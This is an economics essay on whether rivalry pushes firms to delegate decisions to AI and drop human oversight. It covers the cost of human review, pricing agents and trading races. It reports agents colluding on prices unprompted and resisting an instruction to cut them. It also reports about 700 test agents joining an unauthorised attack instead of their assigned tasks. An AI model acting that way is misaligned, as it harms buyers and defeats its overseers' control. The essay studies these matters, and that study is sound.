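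The models can collude without being told to. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), AI agents whose only instruction was to maximise profit charged more than the competitive price over 300 periods. Explicitly telling them to collude made the collusion 38 per cent more profitable. When the researchers told the agents to minimise prices, the agents still kept a substantial profit margin, which suggests that an owner who wanted low prices might have trouble getting them.

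### Language models that hold back output

Where firms choose quantities, the theory of hired managers predicts that delegation will make competition harsher, but language models have so far softened it. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), GPT-4 decided how much firms produced and how much they invested in lowering their costs. In nine runs with two such firms, output fell to as little as half the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single round). Average prices ranged from 110 to more than 180 per cent of the equilibrium price, and profits were usually higher too.

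Two findings suggest that the models' restraint did not come simply from being bad at the task. First, they chose close to the most profitable level of investment while holding back output. Second, GPT-4 settled at the competitive level in all three runs against a program that always made its most profitable reply to the last round. The restraint appeared only when the other side also held back. These are small samples from a model now several generations old. But newer reasoning models priced higher than older ones in Hillenbrand's tests, so there is little reason to expect better models to compete harder.

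In a market with five unequal firms, prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the competitive level. The four larger firms cut output, while the smallest, with 5 per cent of the market, produced more than usual and in some cases more than doubled its profit. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms' agents with a program that makes the best immediate reply, prices fell almost to the competitive level.

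GPT-4 probably showed more restraint than the aggressive managers for two reasons. The owners in the theory reward sales, while GPT-4 was told to seek profit. The theory's managers also choose only once, while GPT-4 had 300 periods to learn that restraint is more profitable. If Alder and Birch let agents place their tree orders, and each agent ordered 2,500 trees every year, each chain would earn £12,500, compared with £11,100 when people ordered and £8,000 with the aggressive managers. Delegating can therefore create a prisoner's dilemma or raise both chains' profits, depending on the goal the owners give their agents.

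### Good for the owners, bad for the buyers

In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood distinguish two problems that can arise in formal games where several people (the principals) each hand their choices to a machine (the agent), and the agents then play against one another. An agent may fail to do what its principal wants, which is a problem of control. The agents may also work badly together even when each serves its principal faithfully, which is a problem of cooperation. The paper proves that even if every agent is perfectly capable and wants exactly what its principal wants, the only equilibrium can leave the principals about as badly off as they could be.

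Human oversight inside each firm mostly addresses control, so it would not get two chains out of a prisoner's dilemma. But Sourbut and colleagues measure success by how well the principals do. That leaves out shoppers, for whom pricing agents that cooperate perfectly are a cartel.

The payoffs from the examples and experiments can be set side by side. The units differ from row to row.

| Decision | Neither delegates | Delegates alone | Keeps alone | Both delegate | Game |
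|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree orders, managers with a sales bonus | 11.1 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The same kind of game with students, fixed pairs (Huck and colleagues) | 416 | 293 | 272 | 253 | None: each keeps |
| Paint prices, reluctant managers | 100 | 103.8 | 119.7 | 126.4 | None: both prefer delegation |
| Prices, colluding algorithm, no override (Normann and colleagues) | 50.3 | 57.5 | 95.2 | 120 | None: both prefer delegation |

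In the rows about prices, a firm that keeps control while its rival delegates does better than it would if neither delegated, because the rival's high prices drive customers to it. So neither firm has to delegate for fear that the other will.

These figures leave out the cost of losing human oversight. Suppose it is a fixed sum for each chain that delegates. For the trees, the chains still face a prisoner's dilemma if that sum is below about £1,400. Between £1,400 and £1,750 they face a stag hunt, and above £1,750 both keep control.

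With paint, if the same loss is no more than about £3,800, both chains delegate and are better off for it. Between £3,800 and £6,700, each delegates only if the other does, and both would prefer that they both did. Between £6,700 and £26,400, each chain keeps people in charge even though both would earn more if both delegated. This is a prisoner's dilemma with the moves swapped, because the firms would like to agree to delegate but rivalry prevents it. In this range, competition keeps people in charge and paint cheaper. A software supplier that could bind both chains to its system would raise their profits, but their customers would pay more.

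## What human oversight costs a firm, and how fast rivals could exploit it

The efficiency gain *g* in the two-shop model was an invented number. It includes whatever a firm saves when nobody has to approve an AI system's decisions. A chain that keeps people in charge could stay in business for decades alongside rivals that don't if that saving is small, but may last only a few years if it is large.

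### What a reviewer costs and what she saves

A firm that has people review an AI system's decisions must pay their wages and act more slowly. It also loses money whenever a reviewer wrongly overrules the system. But reviewers also catch errors, handle unusual cases, and help the firm avoid lawsuits and fines.

Suppose an AI system proposes Alder's prices and gets 20 in every 1,000 wrong, which costs Alder £50 each time. A reviewer who earns £20 an hour spends a minute on each price. She catches 60 per cent of the errors, but she also changes 3 per cent of the correct prices, at a cost of £10 each. For every 1,000 prices she reviews, the results are:

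| What she reviews | System's errors | Saved by catching errors | Lost to wrong overrides | Wages | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every price | 20 | £600 | £294 | £333 | −£27 |
| Every price, with a better system | 10 | £300 | £297 | £333 | −£330 |
| Only unusual prices | 100 | £3,000 | £270 | £333 | +£2,397 |

Wrong overrides cost Alder nearly as much as the reviewer's wages. Without those overrides, reviewing every price in the first row would earn Alder £267. If a better system makes half as many errors, the reviewer has half as many to catch for the same wages. Alder does far better if she reviews only prices likely to be wrong, such as those of new products.

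Rare disasters could change this. If one price in 10,000 caused a scandal that cost Alder £50,000, and the reviewer caught 60 per cent of those too, she would save another £3,000 per 1,000 prices. Reviewing everything would then pay with either system. But if most of the harm fell on shoppers, a firm that counted only its own losses might still stop reviewing. AI agents may make large losses more likely. They act fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a firm's work, as Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026).

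The table also leaves out delay. Alder could avoid the delay by letting prices take effect at once and checking them afterwards, but then it would have delegated the decision. Waiting until the afternoon to change the price of a drill probably costs a hardware shop little, but a delay of a few seconds could wipe out the profit for a firm that trades shares.

Programmers who use AI agents already seem to require human approval mainly where mistakes could do serious harm. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of "loops", instructions that let a coding agent keep working without a person prompting each step. Thirty-six per cent included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, involved money, or affected live systems or outsiders. Fortune (2025) reports that junior lawyers now check and edit AI drafts instead of doing the initial research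 and writing, and remain responsible for the accuracy of the final work.

### Do reviewers improve on the software?

The evidence is fairly discouraging for having people review every AI decision. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Heydari cites in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (2026), found that people working with AI did much better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. So where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Results varied a good deal between tasks, and the systems in these experiments are now old.

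Studies of courts have had similar results, although judges, unlike managers, have no rivals. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, describes a 2019 experiment in which people who saw an algorithm's advice predicted better than people who didn't, but worse than the algorithm. In a study of real judges, those who received an algorithm's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. A 2025 study found that some judges did better than the algorithm. A firm that recorded its managers' overrides could work out which managers to trust to overrule the AI, and so reduce the cost of wrong overrides.

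In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) looked for the best way to divide decisions between people and AI in a fact-checking experiment. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the remaining cases to people, who could see its prediction. Automation was valuable in this experiment, but giving people AI assistance had negligible benefit.

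As models improve, firms may also give up more quality by keeping people involved. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers carry out professional tasks, some with one of 13 language models and some without AI. AI raised the average grade experts gave the work from 3.32 to 3.91 out of seven and made people faster. Models with more training compute did better work on their own, but people did no better with them than with models trained with less. Merali suggests that users stop once the work seems good enough.

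The pay scheme may have encouraged this, because a grade of 5 doubled a participant's pay and a 6 or 7 earned no more. Still, the average was below 5, so many participants could have gained from better work. They were writing reports and making slides with a chatbot, not approving finished decisions. But if reviewers behave the same way, a firm that insists on human involvement gives up more quality with each new model.

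Firms can save a lot of labour without removing people altogether. In a Swedish mammography trial that Heydari discusses, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. This cut the reading work by 44.3 per cent compared with having two radiologists read every scan without AI, and it found a similar number of cancers. A later follow-up found that screening with AI was more sensitive, with no rise in false alarms. A radiologist still read every scan. The trial had no group in which AI acted alone, so it can't show what the remaining radiologist cost or contributed.

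*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) argues for partial human oversight of AI systems that carry out scientific research, because full automation lowers quality where the work needs expert judgement, and approval at every step removes the efficiency gain. Its system offers seven levels of human involvement, including one that pauses at only three points: choosing the literature, designing the experiment and checking the final paper.

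These studies measure the quality of individual decisions. Human oversight also includes the ability to stop a system and take over from it, which may be worth paying for even if reviewers rarely improve a decision. But for approving individual cases, the evidence suggests that reviewing every case is expensive and that firms have a cheaper alternative.

### Why better AI makes attention more expensive

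A reviewer may approve decisions without really looking at them. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Recruiters with a worse system stayed more alert and improved with practice.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) explain why a firm may struggle to get human reviewers to check an AI's work carefully. A manager can't see how carefully a reviewer is checking, but can see whether the results are right and pay her accordingly. But when the AI is right almost every time, a reviewer who approves everything is too. As errors become rarer, the firm has to pay her more to make careful checking worthwhile. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

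*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a general model of paying a person to review an AI's answers. The AI is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), so the final answer is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). Her effort matters only when the AI is wrong. If she receives a fixed reward for each correct answer, her expected pay must be at least C/*p* to keep her effort above a given level, where C depends only on that level, so halving the AI's error rate doubles the minimum pay.

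Suppose that *q*(*e*) = *e*, and that effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2 pounds per price. If Alder pays her £R for each correct price, she chooses *e* = R*p*. To have her catch 60 per cent of the errors, Alder must set R at 0.6/*p*.

| Errors per 1,000 prices | Reward needed for each correct price |
|---|---|
| 100 | £6 |
| 20 | £30 |
| 10 | £60 |
| 1 | £600 |

The effort costs her only 18p per price, so no shop would pay these rewards. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in this position might delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. In earlier theoretical work, Athey, Bryan and Gans similarly concluded that a firm may invest less in its AI's reliability if it wants its employees to make an effort.

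Cleverer pay schemes might help. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as the error rate *p* falls, but their general minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/*p*. If the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the minimum for a simple reward rises a hundredfold, while the general minimum triples if the reviewer values every extra pound equally. The actual cost could be well above either minimum, so this doesn't prove that a cheap scheme exists.

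They also propose solving this by planting errors. Suppose Alder puts 50 deliberately wrong prices into every 1,000 and pays the reviewer £12 for each one she corrects. She can't tell which prices are planted, so she checks them all, and her optimal effort is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. She finds 30 of the planted errors and earns £360, however rare the system's own errors become. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and Alder must remove those she misses before they reach the shops.

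This makes her attention affordable, but Alder still loses money on it. With ten real errors per 1,000 prices, she catches six and saves Alder £300, less than the £360 it pays her. As AI improves, it gets harder to motivate reviewers to check carefully, and there are fewer errors for them to find. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. At Alder, that would make it easier to review only the unusual prices.

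A firm may drop an employee even when her work adds more value than her effort costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models financiers who pay a worker when a project succeeds. Better AI makes success more likely even if the worker does nothing, so the financier has to pay her more to get any effort. Suppose a project returns £110,000 with a worker and £100,000 with AI alone, and it takes £15,000 in pay to get her to make an effort that costs her £2,000. The financier receives £95,000 with her and £100,000 without her, and so prefers AI alone, although the project then loses £10,000 of output to save £2,000 of effort.

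A monopolist would make the same choice, so this route to delegation is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt between firms. Alder would not change its decision if Birch promised to keep its own workers. The employee bears the whole loss, giving up £15,000 in pay and being spared only £2,000 of effort, while investors gain £5,000.

### When a small improvement ends human review

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle (2026)* predicts long periods in which firms automate almost nothing, followed by rapid adoption after a better AI model, a cut in running costs, or a regulator's decision to certify a system as safe. In the paper's model, a firm gives a task to AI as soon as the AI's cost, including an allowance for risk, falls below a person's, so improvements too small to reach that threshold have no effect.

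Alder faces a threshold of this kind. With the wages and override costs in the example, reviewing every price saves money only if the system gets more than about 21 in 1,000 wrong. If every product had the same error rate, an upgrade that cut it from 22 to 20 in 1,000 would end all review at once. If error rates differed, Alder might stop reviewing nail prices this year and power tool prices in three years' time. Its total spending on review would then fall gradually, even though review of each product stopped abruptly.

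*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) also argues that automation is a matter of degree, ranging from none through partial to full, and stresses that the costs of AI depend on the task and on how accurate the work has to be. A firm might automate most of a job cheaply but keep people for the last few percentage points of accuracy because automating those would be too expensive.

Thresholds can also make firms look as if they are racing when they aren't. If Alder and Birch buy the same software, one upgrade may make human review unprofitable at both chains in the same month. Each would then drop review even if the other kept it.

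### How long a human-run firm could last

If the annual growth rate of firms that keep oversight is *d* lower than that of their rivals, then after *t* years their size relative to those rivals will be e^(−*dt*) times what it was at the start. This relative size halves every (ln 2)/*d* years.

| Growth gap per year | Time for relative size to halve | Relative size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | About 200 years | 97% |
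| 2% | 35 years | 82% |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 14% |

Relative size differs from market share. If Alder and Birch each start with half the market, and Alder's size relative to Birch's then halves, Alder still has a third of the market.

The first row comes from Alder's prices. Suppose Alder has sales of £100 million a year and reviews all 20,000 prices every week, even though the better system makes this unprofitable. At a net loss of £330 per 1,000 prices, review costs about £343,000 a year, or 0.34 per cent of sales. Suppose also that Alder has £50 million of capital and grows only by reinvesting half its profits. Review then reduces its investment by about £172,000 a year, which lowers its annual growth rate by 0.34 percentage points. On these figures, Alder could keep reviewing every price for generations. If Birch used the same saving to cut prices, its customers would save 34p on £100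 of shopping, and few people would switch shops for that amount.

With the same capital and reinvestment, a gap of 20 per cent would require oversight to cost Alder £20 million a year. If its profits were only £5 million, it would run out of money before it could shrink gradually. The exponential formula therefore applies only to firms that can afford the cost of oversight. Once that cost exceeds a firm's whole profit, its survival depends on how long its owners and lenders will cover the losses.

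Overseeing prices is only part of the cost. A firm that needed human approval for every message, purchase and design change could fall behind much faster, especially if its rivals' systems dealt directly with each other. These examples show why Critch's claim that companies which hold back will "fall behind" is incomplete without a rate. A firm that values control has little reason to give it up if it falls behind by 0.34 per cent a year, but may have no choice if the rate is 20 per cent.

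### Christiano's reply to Critch

Paul Christiano made a version of this objection to Critch's story about a web of automated companies. He argued that people who care about something besides growth lose ground very slowly to those who care only about growth, because keeping humans safe and comfortable would take only a small part of a rich economy's resources. In his example, he saves 95 per cent of his income while most people save 99 per cent, and by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, his share of it has fallen by about half.

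The loss is even smaller if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate. His wealth then multiplies by 10,000^(95/99), or about 6,900, while the economy multiplies by 10,000, so he loses about 31 per cent of his original share. To lose half, he would have to save only about 92 per cent. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers.

How many years this takes depends on how fast the economy grows. At 3 per cent a year, growing 10,000-fold takes about 300 years. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, it would take about 30 years, so Christiano's third would disappear within a person's career.

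The example is also about how much people save, whereas oversight could reduce the return on each pound invested. If oversight made a firm's growth rate 10 per cent lower than its rivals', the firm would grow by 2.7 per cent a year when they grew by 3. By the time the rivals had grown 10,000-fold, the firm's size relative to theirs would have fallen to 40 per cent of its original level. If oversight halved the firm's growth rate, its relative size would fall to 1 per cent of that level. Christiano's conclusion follows if oversight is cheap, but his arithmetic can't establish that oversight is cheap.

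Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but thought ruthless efficiency could bring a larger advantage in the early years. He imagined a group within one society that gradually comes to favour efficient business over other human values. Its gains are too small at any moment to alarm regulators, but they add up over time. Copying the group's methods or investing in its companies then becomes the easiest way for a rival society to keep its influence.

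Delegation can spread much faster through copying than through growth. If one in five of the remaining human-run firms copied its automated rivals each year, half would have automated in just over three years, even if all firms grew at the same rate. But the two parts of Critch's answer work against each other. If Birch copies Alder quickly, Alder's small advantage has no time to add up. And if the advantage is small, it is unclear why a firm that values human control would give up that control to catch up. Christiano similarly asked why the ruthless group was better at gaining influence in the first place. Firms could copy because they fear being last or wrongly believe the advantage is large, though Critch didn't rely on either explanation.

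Critch also gave the example of a board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Christiano replied that an AI that drifts from its owners' wishes unless they keep checking it is badly made, and that the best remedy is to build a better one. An AI that reliably served its shareholders could run a fully automated company at full speed and still hand over the profits.

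Much of this disagreement depends on how much staff time and delay the meetings involve. If a few people can correct a company's AI in a couple of days a year, boards have little to gain by stopping. If correction takes a large staff and holds up thousands of decisions, a board that insists on it could lose to one that doesn't. Neither Christiano nor Critch estimated how much time or staff it would take. The boards' wish that the others would stop would fit either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

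### Gradual change inside firms and sudden exit

The exponential formula assumes that human-run firms shrink at a steady rate. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes two other possibilities. Its model separates competence, or how well a firm's members do their tasks, from coordination, or how well they work together as the firm grows.

In the example, six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse, so a team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both. Two coordinators are poor at both skills but good at helping others work together. Firms can also use any number of identical AI agents, which cost 1 each to run. A person could also get 1 by staying out of these firms.

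In the first case, people and AI work in the same firm. The AI coordinates almost as well as the best people, scoring 0.96 against their 0.97, and its score at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. As the AI improves, the firm steadily reduces its human specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a person) to none, though no rival firm forces them out.

In the second case, people work in human-only firms. The AI's task score stays at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. All 12 specialists keep their jobs until that score reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper, the human-only firms disappear, and all 12 lose their jobs at once. The AI is still worse at both tasks than a balanced human team, but it can work in larger groups.

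Under the paper's formulas, a 5 per cent improvement in AI output is enough to take the specialists from full employment to none. A member of a balanced human team produces 13.8 units, while an AI agent produces about 13.4 when its coordination score is 0.84 and about 14.1 when it is 0.86. Before AI output passes the human level, human-only firms can stay competitive by lowering wages, as long as their employees have no better alternative, so the number of such firms would give no warning of the change.

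Real firms would probably not disappear so suddenly. In the model, customers have no loyalty and firms adjust at once, whereas a hardware chain has leases, regular customers and perhaps some savings. Imas and colleagues stress that their results are scenarios, not forecasts. They also think today's AI agents coordinate poorly. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, about 700 agents meant to work separately joined in an unauthorised attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead of doing their assigned tasks.

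A chain whose managers oversee AI is more like the mixed firm than the human-only one, so Alder's position is closer to the gradual case. Human approval could still put Alder at risk of sudden exit if it interfered with how the agents worked together. In the paper's example, lowering a firm's average coordination score by 0.01 cuts a six-member firm's output by about 2 per cent, but a 1,000-member firm's by about 7 per cent. If every handover between agents had to wait for a person, oversight that would do little harm to a small firm might make a very large one uncompetitive.

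## Whether rivals' moves drive firms to delegate

The cost of human oversight limits how much rivals can gain by dropping it, but it doesn't show how firms react to one another. Researchers have studied those reactions for decades, mostly in industries without AI. They have found many cases of firms racing each other, but much less evidence on whether those firms would like to stop.

### How firms react to one another

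Early tests of the Red Queen effect in business looked at which firms failed. *The Red Queen Effect* (Delacour and Liarte, 2012) reviews this research, including Barnett and Hansen's 1996 study of 2,970 retail banks in Illinois between 1900 and 1993. Recent experience of competition helped these banks survive, but those that had faced many different generations of rivals were more likely to fail, perhaps because what worked against one generation was of little use against the next.

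Data on 171 makers of hard disk drives from 1956 to 1998 give an idea of the size of the effect. In one statistical model, a manufacturer's usual risk of leaving the market is multiplied by

e^(−0.0119E + 0.0039R),

where E measures the competition it survived while it was small, and R adds up the same experience for its small domestic rivals. A manufacturer with an E of 100 has its risk cut by 70 per cent. If it has three rivals with the same experience in the same product lines, R is 300, and its risk returns to 98 per cent of the original level. All four have become tougher, and none is noticeably safer. The estimate for rivals' experience is the less certain of the two.

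These manufacturers and banks were not handing their decisions to machines. The pattern could arise even if no firm reacted to another, because competition removes weak firms and leaves strong ones to face each other. Delegation could spread in the same way, without any manager deciding to copy a rival, if firms that kept people in charge failed.

*The Red Queen effect* (Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues, 2008) studied individual moves instead of failures. The researchers searched almost 77,000 press articles on the main competitors in 11 American industries, according to *Research by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*, from the University of Maryland's Smith School. They found more than 4,700 moves, such as price changes, new products and expansions into new areas. They then counted the days until a rival responded and looked at how the first firm performed. A firm's moves improved its performance,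 but they also provoked more and faster responses from rivals, which hurt its performance. The strength of the effect depended on the industry and the firm's position in it.

Smith concluded that it is "always better to act, and act quickly", even if rivals respond. If so, acting is close to a dominant strategy, but the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if firms are also worse off when all of them act than when none do. Suppose each of three airlines can hold a fare sale that earns it 5, whatever its rivals do. If each sale costs each rival 2, three sales leave every airline 1 better off. If each sale costs each rival 3, three sales leave every airline 1 worse off, and the airlines are in a prisoner's dilemma.

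Grimm and Smith believe this kind of competition makes whole industries fitter. Their example is the American airlines that came to resemble Southwest and became more efficient, though some went out of business. Passengers may have received much of the benefit. It is also hard to know how much a firm that didn't make a move would have earned by making one, because firms tend to act when they have something good to launch.

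Derfus and colleagues could only count moves that the press reported. A newspaper might report that Alder has cut the price of paint, but probably not that software chose the new price. Birch would be responding to the lower price, which its managers could match at their next meeting without buying software. Competition would spread delegation only if Birch could not match Alder's results without delegating too.

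Firms sometimes copy each other's methods, even bad ones. A study of 425 films, described in Delacour and Liarte's review, found that studios imitated one another's strategies even when this led to poorer results. In *Red Queen competitive imitation in the UK mobile phone industry*, Giachetti, Lampel and Li Pira (2017) examined how widely and quickly vendors copied each other between 1997 and 2008. They argue that imitation sets off a Red Queen process whose effect depends on how varied the industry's designs are.

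A firm may also respond to similar rivals by becoming different. Queen's University's Smith School reports that firms make more numerous and varied competitive moves when rivals are moderately close to their position in the market. When rivals are extremely close, firms simplify what they do and look for a new position. If every other hardware chain ran on AI, Alder might do well by having staff who could explain which drill to buy.

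The benefits of copying can also take time to appear. Among 30 mobile telecoms firms between 1996 and 2005, investment in technology was associated with higher productivity straight away, but with higher profits only after six quarters. Someone who looked at those firms after a year might have concluded that the investment had not raised profits.

### Trading at speeds no person can match

Share trading has gone further than most industries in letting machines act without human approval. People handled most trades until the early 2000s, but computers now do. Some firms use them to compete to trade a few millionths of a second before their rivals.

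Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in a supermarket at £10.00. The price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and the shares are now worth £10.02. Several firms see this at almost the same moment and try to buy at £10.00, while the seller tries to withdraw its offer. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, so one firm has to win, even if they all have the same information and equally good computers.

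These races are hard to see in ordinary trading records, which omit the traders who lose them. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the 350 largest listed companies, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. The data contain 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

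Shares in each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, at least 20,000 times as long, so no one could have approved these trades individually. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of trading in these shares.

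Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. They made about 80 per cent of the trades that took up an outdated offer, and other firms had posted 58 per cent of those offers. Firms that post offers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay for the races too. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at £42 for every £1 million of shares traded, or around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

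The race for speed can easily become a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose six firms equally share £60 million a year in race winnings, and a faster data link costs £6 million a year. The first firm to buy one wins every race and keeps £54 million instead of £10 million. The others win nothing unless they buy one too. Once all six have bought one, each wins £10 million again but keeps only £4 million after paying for the link.

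In this example, the firms regret paying for the links, but not necessarily letting computers choose the trades. Aquilina and colleagues report that trading became cheaper as computers replaced people, with most of the savings coming between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms later spent heavily to cut their reaction times from thousandths of a second to millionths. Replacing people therefore looks more like a preference for delegation, while the later contest for speed looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. But the London data were recorded after computers had replaced people, so they can't show whether some firms would have kept human traders if their rivals had.

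#### Did the traders want to stop?

In 2019 the exchange operator Cboe proposed a delay of four thousandths of a second on its EDGA exchange, to protect firms that post offers from trading at outdated prices. XTX Markets (2019), a trading firm, wrote to the American regulator in support. FIA (2019), an industry association, reported that its Principal Traders Group opposed all artificial delays and knew of no data showing that such delays helped investors. Opponents included large trading firms, fund managers and groups representing mutual funds, according to Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump*. The regulator rejected the plan as discriminatory. An earlier proposal for a delay in gold and silver futures had drawn three comments in favour and seven against.

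Firms in a prisoner's dilemma could also have opposed these delays, so the opposition does not show that most traders enjoy the race. In the example, each firm keeps £4 million when all six have fast links and would keep £10 million if none did. A rule that ended trades at outdated prices would leave them no winnings to share. They would therefore prefer a truce to the race, but would still prefer the race to the rule. Firms' views on a rule are good evidence about which game they are in only if the rule would leave them the gains they could have made by holding back together.

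Some traders found a way to spend less on the race. Rival firms planned to build a shared network, which Markets Media described as a possible truce. At the time, an astronomer who studied these networks estimated that six to ten microwave networks linked Chicago with data centres in New Jersey. If the six firms in the example shared one £6 million link, each would keep £9 million, almost as much as if they all gave up fast links.

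But sharing a network did not slow the traders down. Quincy Data's *McKay Brothers and Go West Combine Forces to Reduce Network Latency* (2025) announced a collaboration to make the connection between Chicago and Tokyo even faster. A consortium of trading firms had created one of the two networks involved. These firms wanted to spend less on competing for speed, and they could do that without bringing people back or slowing down.

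### When investment firms adopt AI

Fund managers compete to find patterns that predict prices. A pattern becomes less profitable as more firms trade on it, because their trades move the price. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* models how AI could speed this up. If a pattern's profitability fades at a rate θ without AI, and AI-driven trading adds δ, half the profit is gone after

(ln 2)/(θ + δ).

The paper sets θ, the monthly rate at which a pattern's profits fade without AI, at 0.012, which gives a half-life of about 58 months. With 70 per cent of institutions using AI, the half-life falls to 18 months, so AI accounts for more than two-thirds of the fading. A pattern that first earned £100,000 a month would then bring in about £2.6 million over its lifetime instead of £8.3 million. The paper calculates δ, the effect of AI on the fading rate, from the 18-month figure, so that figure is not an independent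 prediction of the model.

As more firms adopt AI, the extra return from using it therefore shrinks, but so does the risk to a manager's career. These invented numbers show how the two effects can combine when AI costs each firm 3:

| Share of firms using AI | Extra return | Effect on manager's career | Manager's net gain from adopting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 2.5 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
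| 50% | 2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

Adoption could settle between 10 and 30 per cent. But if it passed a tipping point between 70 and 90 per cent, the remaining managers would adopt AI too, even though it would then cost their firms more than it earned. If managers considered only the money, adoption would settle only at the lower level. The table describes a stag hunt if the managers also prefer the outcome with little AI, as they might if they share in their funds' profits.

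The paper concludes that firms adopt more AI than is best for society, because each firm ignores the profits its trading takes from others and the danger that similar systems will all sell at once. In the model, human analysts help steady the market because their mistakes are independent, so a firm that keeps its analysts also benefits firms that don't (a positive externality).

Both effects are plausible, but the paper goes too far when it concludes that the investors who adopt AI gain nothing in total. That conclusion rests on the last firm to adopt, which just breaks even. In the model, however, AI costs some firms less than others. If AI brings in 3 and the last firm to adopt pays 3 for it, a firm that pays only 1 keeps 2 and has no reason to prefer that no firm had adopted AI.

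The paper's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Its finding that investors' portfolios became 42 per cent more alike between 2013 and 2024 comes from simulated portfolios designed to resemble real ones. Its figures for the share of firms using AI are inconsistent. Its explanation of the American stock market's sudden crash in May 2010 puts that share at about 70 per cent, but its history of adoption puts it below 20 per cent for the same period. The first figure seems to include simple trading algorithms, which the model's definition of AI excludes.

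### What companies have handed over

In the model, a firm is an adopter if it uses AI to forecast prices or choose investments, even if a person keeps control of the trades by placing every order. A firm where people make the forecasts and software carries out the trades would not count as an adopter, though it has delegated part of the job. Most figures on the spread of AI don't clearly separate adoption from delegation.

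The first three figures below come from *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, which takes the first and third from other sources. The last comes from an article by Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton business school.

| Figure | What it counts | Evidence of delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| 91% of asset managers use AI or plan to | Use and intentions together | No |
| The 50 largest investment institutions all mention AI in their filings, up from about 25% in 2016 | Words in company reports | No |
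| Algorithms handle 60–80% of American share trading | Trades | Yes, though many follow simple rules |
| 75% of surveyed workers used AI at work in 2024 | People using a tool | No, since the worker may make every decision |

Announcements and user surveys therefore give high numbers but little information about control. The best evidence that systems act without approval comes from places where someone can observe their actions directly, such as stock exchanges and the German petrol stations whose prices responded to one another.

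Figures on the use of AI for staff scheduling would be as ambiguous as retailers' statements that AI agents manage their stock. A system might draft the rota for one of Alder's shops and let the manager change it, or it might send shifts straight to employees' phones. Alder could buy the same product either way, so researchers would need to know how often managers change the rota.

Customer service is a clearer case, because an AI system that answers customers directly acts without a person approving each answer. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

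Klarna could do this while rivals were still automating, which suggests that it was able to bear the disadvantage of having more people in this part of its business. But customers notice bad service quickly, and they may never find out that a person checked a price. A firm that brings back human approval of its prices might therefore win fewer customers than one that brings back human service.

### "We had to"

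In February 2026 Block, the American payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the decision to AI tools and said the business was strong. He predicted that most companies would make similar changes within a year, and said he would rather make them on his own terms than be forced to later.

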